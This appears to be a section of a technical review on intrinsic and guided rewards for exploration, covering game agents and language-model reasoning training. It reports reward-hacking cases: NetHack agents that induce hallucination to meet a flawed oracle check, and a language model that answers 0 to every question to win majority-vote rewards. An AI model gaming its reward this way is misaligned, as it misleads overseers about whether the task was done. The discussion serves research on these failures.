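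One of the skills suggests how human knowledge can improve exploration. In the dark mines, the agent learned to walk to the edge of the lit area and place a torch there, which lit more of the map and gave it a new edge to walk to. A plain novelty bonus might reward the same behaviour, but only after the agent had found and lit a torch by chance.

The result is weaker evidence about why novelty bonuses failed in Craftax. The researchers kept the character's health above a minimum so that episodes wouldn't end too early, which removed much of the danger that may have stopped earlier agents in the dungeon. They also didn't test an agent with a novelty bonus under the same conditions.

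### Steering skill discovery

Human guidance can also reduce the number of useless or harmful skills that agents learn from a diversity reward. Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, started with METRA, which encourages skills to reach states that take a long time to get to. Their method, FoG, multiplies METRA's reward by a score f for the state the agent reaches:

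r = f(s′) · r_METRA

The score is 1 for a desirable state and a smaller number α for an undesirable one. For camera images, the score comes from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. The researchers wrote one description of a robot standing normally and one of a robot that had flipped over, and the score is 1 if the image matches the first better.

With METRA, a simulated two-legged cheetah flipped over in more than 70 percent of episodes. With FoG, it flipped less than with any other method that learned to move around, and still covered about as much ground as with METRA. In another test, the researchers used FoG to train a humanoid robot to behave in a "twisted" way, a quality that would be hard to write as a formula. When people compared videos of the robot trained with each method, they picked FoG's as the more twisted 90 percent of the time.

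The intrinsic reward was still necessary, because robots rewarded only with CLIP's scores learned static poses. Too strict a score could also stop exploration. With α = 0, a four-legged robot flipped in less than 20 percent of episodes but stayed near its starting point. With α = 0.1, it stopped flipping and explored much farther. When the researchers trained the cheetah both to avoid flipping and to stay out of one area, it learned only the first. They also found no way to use FoG's skills for later tasks in a simulated kitchen.

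Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, replace the text descriptions with a few labels. In most of their tasks, the agent receives 40 labels of "good", "neutral" or "bad", each for a clip of 20 steps. The method places states in an abstract space where consecutive states lie close together, and weights each state by its distance d to the nearest example of each label:

w(s) = (e^−d_neutral + 2e^−d_good) / (e^−d_bad + e^−d_neutral + e^−d_good)

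The agent's skill-discovery reward is multiplied by a weight that is higher near good examples, so the agent gains more from exploring there. A state at distance 1 from a good example, 2 from a neutral one and 3 from a bad one has a weight of about 1.58. Swapping the good and bad distances lowers the weight to about 0.42.

In one task, a simulated ant had to stay out of the southern half of its world. Its score was the number of safe squares it visited minus the number of unsafe ones. METRA averaged −1,426, while COLLIE averaged 1,333, close to the 1,381 scored by a version with a hand-written signal. Even with only ten labels, COLLIE averaged 801.

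COLLIE's skills were then tested on moving without entering the unsafe area. The average skill scored 1,054, compared with −1,897 for METRA, but the best skills were much closer, at 1,460 for COLLIE and 1,249 for METRA. METRA had found at least one useful skill among many harmful ones, which fits the argument about useless skills. This was an easy test for the guidance because it penalised what the labels had already marked as bad. The labels also came from a program that applied the task's rule perfectly, so the experiment shows how few labels the method needs but doesn't test how well it would work with labels from ordinary people.

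### Reward design by other means

These methods are meant to save designers from writing rewards, but they replace much of that work with decisions about what the descriptions mention, which examples go into the prompt and which clips count as good. In ELLM, six of the ten sensible actions that earned rewards appeared in the prompt's examples. Du and colleagues also tried a prompt with only two example goals, and agents did about as well in pretraining. But that prompt gave more detailed instructions, including one to use knowledge of Minecraft, the game on which Crafter is based.

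The guidance can also omit a necessary step, just as a hand-written reward can. ELLM's language model never suggested making a wood pickaxe, which the player needs to mine stone. Automatic descriptions of the agent's actions add other errors. When Du and colleagues trained a network to produce these descriptions, chopping a tree often also earned the reward for chopping grass, because the descriptions were similar. Chopping grass itself went unrewarded, because people had described it as collecting a sapling. ELLM's performance dropped but remained fairly good.

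Motif produced a more elaborate failure. One NetHack task gives a reward for finding the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon, and Motif agents succeeded about 30 percent of the time. But they almost never left the first level. They waited for a particular monster, killed it and ate its body, which made them hallucinate. If another monster then looked like the oracle, the game counted the task as complete. Agents trained only on the task reward didn't find this loophole. Those trained with the intrinsic reward had learned to survive long enough to use it. With a reworded prompt that meant nearly the same thing, agents went down to look for the real oracle.

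The game's test for success was flawed, and better exploration made the flaw easier to exploit. This weakens the case for combining an intrinsic reward with a sparse task reward and relying on the sparse reward to define success.

Newer methods remove some of the manual work. Bornemann and colleagues criticise ELLM and OMNI for relying on hand-made descriptions, and note that several Minecraft agents depend on an interface with 13,000 lines of code. CODE-SHARP doesn't need such an interface, but it needs either the game's source code or a structured description of the starting state. Source code contains the rules that an agent would otherwise have to discover. A real house has no source code, so the AI2-THOR test, which used only the description of the starting state, is better evidence of how the method might perform on a household robot.

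Defenders of guidance can accept most of this and still argue that guidance saves work. Klissarov and colleagues point out that supplying knowledge by hand for each task doesn't scale, whereas a language model's general knowledge can serve many tasks. In NetHack, adding one sentence to the prompt made agents collect 106 percent more gold or kill 150 percent more monsters. ELLM likewise used one round of pretraining for seven Crafter tasks. The designer of a household robot could connect the language model to the camera once and reuse its knowledge of where cups, coats and toys belong.

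So far, there is better evidence for such reuse within an environment than between environments. Crafter and Housekeep needed different descriptions and different kinds of question. For a single task with a simple rule, writing the reward directly may be easier and work better. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a hand-written rule kept robots out of forbidden areas better than CLIP did, although a hand-written reward to discourage flipping worked poorly.

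When several tasks share the same pretraining, mistakes in the guidance affect all of them. An agent without the wood pickaxe can't learn any later task that requires stone. Du and colleagues suggest adding a novelty bonus to the language model's reward, which would encourage the agent to try things missing from the model's output.

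## Intrinsic rewards in language model training

In Crafter and NetHack, language models supplied goals or preferences for other agents, but a language model can also be the agent. Its actions are the tokens it writes (words or parts of words), and its state is the text so far. Some researchers add an intrinsic bonus to the model's reward for correct answers, which has raised average scores on mathematics tests by about two percentage points. Others replace that reward with an internal signal, such as the model's confidence. Scores then often rise quickly but tend to fall if training continues.

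### Fifty thousand choices at every step

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000ⁿ possible strings of n tokens, or about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of a hundred tokens. Nearly every long answer is therefore new, so a bonus based on exact visit counts would be the same for a correct solution, a wrong one and a page of random characters.

In a self-contained task such as a maths problem, a language model's environment has many possible states, but it moves between them in a simple way. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Count Counts* that the next state is just the old text plus the new token. This step is not random, and the model can see the whole text. The reward is sparse, though, because it comes only after the last token.

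Pretraining on human text narrows the search enormously, because the model starts out assigning very little probability to gibberish. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A perplexity of 2 means that it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. At that perplexity, there are about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, plausible strings of a hundred tokens, which is still far too many to enumerate.

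A pretrained model can find some rewards without any exploration bonus, whereas an agent typing random tokens would almost never solve a math problem. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, solved 54 percent of the problems in the MATH500 test before any reinforcement learning.

### Learning from checked answers

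The usual extrinsic reward comes from a program that compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same problem and gives each one an *advantage*:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The right answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so training makes the right ones more likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

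This training can make a model settle too early on one way to answer. Dai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CDE*, try to prevent this with Curiosity-Driven Exploration, which adds a bonus to the checked-answer reward. They first tried to count similar answers by turning each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and sorting the lists into cells. Exact strings had been too different to count, but the embeddings were so alike that most answers landed in the same cell or neighbouring ones.

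### Perplexity and disagreement as bonuses

Dai and colleagues instead used the probability π that the model itself gives to each token:

B = −(1/T) · Σ log π(o_t | q, o_<t)

q is the problem, o_t is the token at position t, o_<t is the text before it, and T is the length of the answer. B is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity. It is about 0.1 if the model typically gave each token in the answer a probability of 0.9, and about 0.7 if the probability was typically 0.5.

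A model that maximised perplexity alone could earn a lot by writing nonsense. The method therefore caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward r:

r′ = r + ω·min(|r|/κ, αB)

The numbers ω and α set the weight and scale of the bonus, and κ sets the cap. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, with ω = α = 1 and κ = 2. With the bonus, a right answer gets 1.1 if B is 0.1 and 1.5 if B is 0.7, because the bonus is capped at 0.5. A wrong answer gets −0.9 or −0.5 for the same two values of B. The method favours unfamiliar right answers and penalises confident mistakes most, while every wrong answer still has a negative reward. An ordinary entropy bonus can't single out confident mistakes, because it depends on all the tokens the model might have written, regardless of which one it wrote.

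The second bonus works with PPO, which also trains a network to estimate how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. Dai and colleagues gave this network several output layers, or *heads*, and trained each on a different random subset of the data. The bonus is the standard deviation of the heads' estimates. If four heads predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the bonus is 0.22, and if they all agree, it is zero. In a linear environment, this disagreement estimates the square root of the quantity that E3B uses as its bonus. Language models don't meet the linearity assumption, but the disagreement fell during training and was lower for training problems than for new ones, as expected of a count-based bonus.

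The perplexity bonus helped only when Dai and colleagues reduced its weight over time. Average accuracy was 48.2 percent with a constant weight, the same as without a bonus, and 50.6 percent with a large weight early in training and none later. The researchers compared four schedules on the same benchmarks they used for their main results, so part of the best schedule's lead may be luck.

### Counting with coin flips

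*Count Counts* returns to visit counts with a method called MERCI. A second copy of the language model, with a small network attached, estimates how often the first has been in a similar state. For each visit, the program draws 20 random numbers, each either 1 or −1, and trains the network to predict them. Because the numbers are random, the network's best prediction for each of the 20 is its average over past visits to that state. After one visit, that average is 1 or −1, and its square is 1. Over more visits, the 1s and −1s mostly cancel, and the square is on average about 1/n after n visits, or 0.01 after 100. The network gives similar outputs for similar states, so the text doesn't have to repeat exactly to count as another visit.

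Zhang and colleagues then filter the bonus in three steps:

1. They keep only the tokens with the highest values in each answer, such as the top 30 percent.
2. They discard isolated tokens and keep runs of several in a row.
3. They remove text that has nothing to do with the task, such as Python code in a maths answer when the model has no way to run it.

The last step deals with irrelevant novelty. The text with the highest estimated novelty included Python code, new lines of reasoning and specialised mathematical terms. The network's estimates didn't show which of these were useful, so people had to specify that the code wasn't useful.

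The method averages what remains, takes the square root and compares the resulting value with those of other answers to the same problem. Only answers with above-average values receive a bonus, which can raise the advantage by at most a set fraction of its size. With a fraction of 0.5, the advantage of a right answer in the earlier example could rise from 1.73 to at most 2.60, and that of a wrong answer from −0.58 to at most −0.29.

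With this cap, MERCI can't guide a model towards its first success on a problem. If every answer is wrong, all the advantages are zero, and the cap keeps them at zero. In games with sparse rewards, reaching a first success is the main reason for adding a bonus. The perplexity bonus can still distinguish between wrong answers if they receive a negative reward, but only by how unfamiliar they are.

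### Gains over the checked reward alone

Both teams trained on a set of about 17,000 maths problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent, but the two teams averaged over different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only for the same model. DAPO is a later refinement of GRPO.

| Model and algorithm | Bonus | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO | Perplexity | 48.2 | 50.6 |
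| Qwen3-4B-Base, PPO | Disagreement among 16 heads | 46.5 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | Coin-flip count | 40.5 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | Coin-flip count | 42.2 | 44.9 |

The gains are consistent but small. Switching from GRPO to DAPO without a bonus helped as much as adding MERCI to GRPO. On the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, the perplexity bonus raised accuracy from about 21 to just over 23 percent, which is less than one extra problem out of the 30 set each year.

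Another experiment trained a Llama model to write database queries and tested it on Spider, a benchmark outside its training data. The model's most likely query was correct for 69.0 percent of questions before training, 74.7 percent after GRPO and 78.0 percent after GRPO with MERCI. But the share of questions for which it found a correct query in 16 attempts fell from 94.6 to 82.9 percent with GRPO, and MERCI's bonus raised it only to 85.6 percent, recovering less than a quarter of the loss. Training made the model better at choosing among queries it could already write but narrowed the range it tried.

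### Confidence as the only reward

Zhao and colleagues removed the answer checker altogether. Their method, Intuitor, rewards *self-certainty*, the average distance between the model's prediction for the next token and a uniform guess:

self-certainty = −(1/(T·V)) · Σ_t Σ_j log(V · p_tj)

V is the size of the vocabulary, and p_tj is the probability of token j at position t. With only four possible tokens, a uniform prediction scores 0. A prediction of 0.7 for one token and 0.1 for each of the others scores 0.43, and a prediction of 0.97 for one and 0.01 for each of the others scores 2.08. This score is nearly the opposite of the perplexity bonus, which is larger when the model is less sure of what it wrote.

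The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems. They compared Intuitor with GRPO on checked answers and with GRPO on *majority votes*, where the most common of the model's own answers counts as correct. The table gives accuracy in percent on two maths tests and two programming tests.

| Test | Before training | Checked answers | Majority vote | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 67.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
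| MATH500 (maths) | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval-O (code) | 23.6 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 41.6 |

Intuitor scored almost as well in maths as the model trained with checked answers and did better on code, although it had trained only on maths. But its maths scores stopped improving early. After ten training steps, Intuitor scored 81.1 percent on GSM8K and 61.8 percent on MATH500, slightly above its final scores. The model trained with checked answers scored lower at that point but kept improving.

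### From early gains to collapse

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, tested three confidence rewards, including self-certainty, on the same 7,500 problems. Their base models generally improved for about 20 steps and then declined, in some cases to below their starting point. A breakdown of Qwen2.5-3B's answers to MATH500 suggests where the early gain came from:

| Training steps | Right answer, required format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
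|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

In the first 20 steps, the model learned to present its answers properly but didn't solve more problems. It then began to solve fewer, although the paper's last total, 235, doesn't match its own breakdown. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of approach, also became rarer. This fits, but doesn't prove, the researchers' explanation that the model had become too confident to reconsider. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little, while a model with extensive maths training kept improving.

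Longer experiments showed the same rise and fall. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems with five internal rewards. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition. Self-certainty and majority voting lasted longest, but even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

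*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example from a model trained on science questions using majority votes as the reward signal. By step 846, the model worked out the correct result in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer to every question. Because all its answers agreed, each earned the full reward.

He and colleagues explain the collapse as *sharpening*. Let p be the probability of the most common answer to a problem. If training on that vote ran to completion, the probability would become

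p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 0.40 rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. Real training moves only part of the way each time, but in the same direction, and the formula is the same for right and wrong answers. When the researchers trained on 25 problems separately with an entropy-based reward, the model's preferred answer changed between right and wrong in only three.

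He and colleagues also varied the number of training problems while keeping the model and the number of steps the same. Training on 32 or 128 problems with majority votes stayed stable for 600 steps, but training on 512 or more led to collapse. This is a rare direct test of the effect of size, measured here as the number of distinct problems. They suggest that with few problems, the model memorises its answers without changing its general behaviour much. Even when nearly all the majority answers to 32 problems were wrong, scores on other maths tests improved.

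### Why wrong votes can help

Sharpening explains what happens to a single problem, but it can't easily explain how training on wrong answers improves performance on other problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) examines how each training step changes the parameters that all problems share. In a typical batch, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output for that problem.

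Errors that differ from problem to problem therefore tend to cancel. Suppose each of 100 wrong labels pushes the parameters by one unit. If the directions are random, the total push is about 10 units, but if they are all the same, it is 100. Across five models, using majority votes as labels gave the same average direction of change as using true answers, within the margin of error. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong for 76 problems, but the training step based on majority votes still made correct answers more likely for 82 percent of them. Flipping 30 percent of the true labels at random left the direction intact, but flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length ruined it.

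This helps explain the early gains but doesn't rule out a later collapse. Wilson and colleagues measured single steps, and report that training on true answers still gave better results in the end. Their account also predicts failure when many problems share the same error, and answering 0 to everything is an extreme case of a shared error.

One remedy is to take votes across rephrased versions of a question, which makes agreement harder to fake. *Co-rewarding* (2025) does this, and its votes stayed accurate on three Qwen models where the accuracy of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. He et al. had models check their own solutions to arithmetic puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve. The accuracy of this reward dropped around step 200, then recovered, and the models kept improving. This kind of self-check depends on whether the arithmetic is correct as well as on the model's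 confidence.

### Different tests for a bonus and a replacement

A bonus only has to produce higher accuracy than the checked reward alone, given the same model, problems and amount of training. If it misleads the model, the cap limits the damage and the designer can switch the bonus off, as Dai and colleagues did.

An internal signal that replaces a reward based on checked answers has to remain accurate throughout training. A short run can't test this, because the early gains may come mostly from formatting. A high reward doesn't show it either, because the reward keeps rising during a collapse. A designer could stop training after 20 steps, but would need some checked answers to know that 20 was the right number. Using those answers brings back part of the extrinsic reward that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

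Both uses provide little evidence about agents that learn an environment from nothing. The bonuses refined models that could already solve some of their training problems. Confidence was a useful reward only because pretraining had made confident answers more likely to be right. An untrained household robot's confidence in its next movement is unrelated to whether that movement helps get a cup into the sink, and rewarding confidence could make the robot repeat whatever it did first. The robot also has to learn what its actions do, whereas the effect of adding a token to a language model's text is always known in advance.

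Even among pretrained models, those with less relevant training tended to collapse sooner. When He and colleagues used majority votes as the reward, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a version further trained on example answers improved at first and collapsed later. Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200, but a related model with extra training in reasoning stayed stable throughout. An agent with no pretraining would probably do worse than all of these models.
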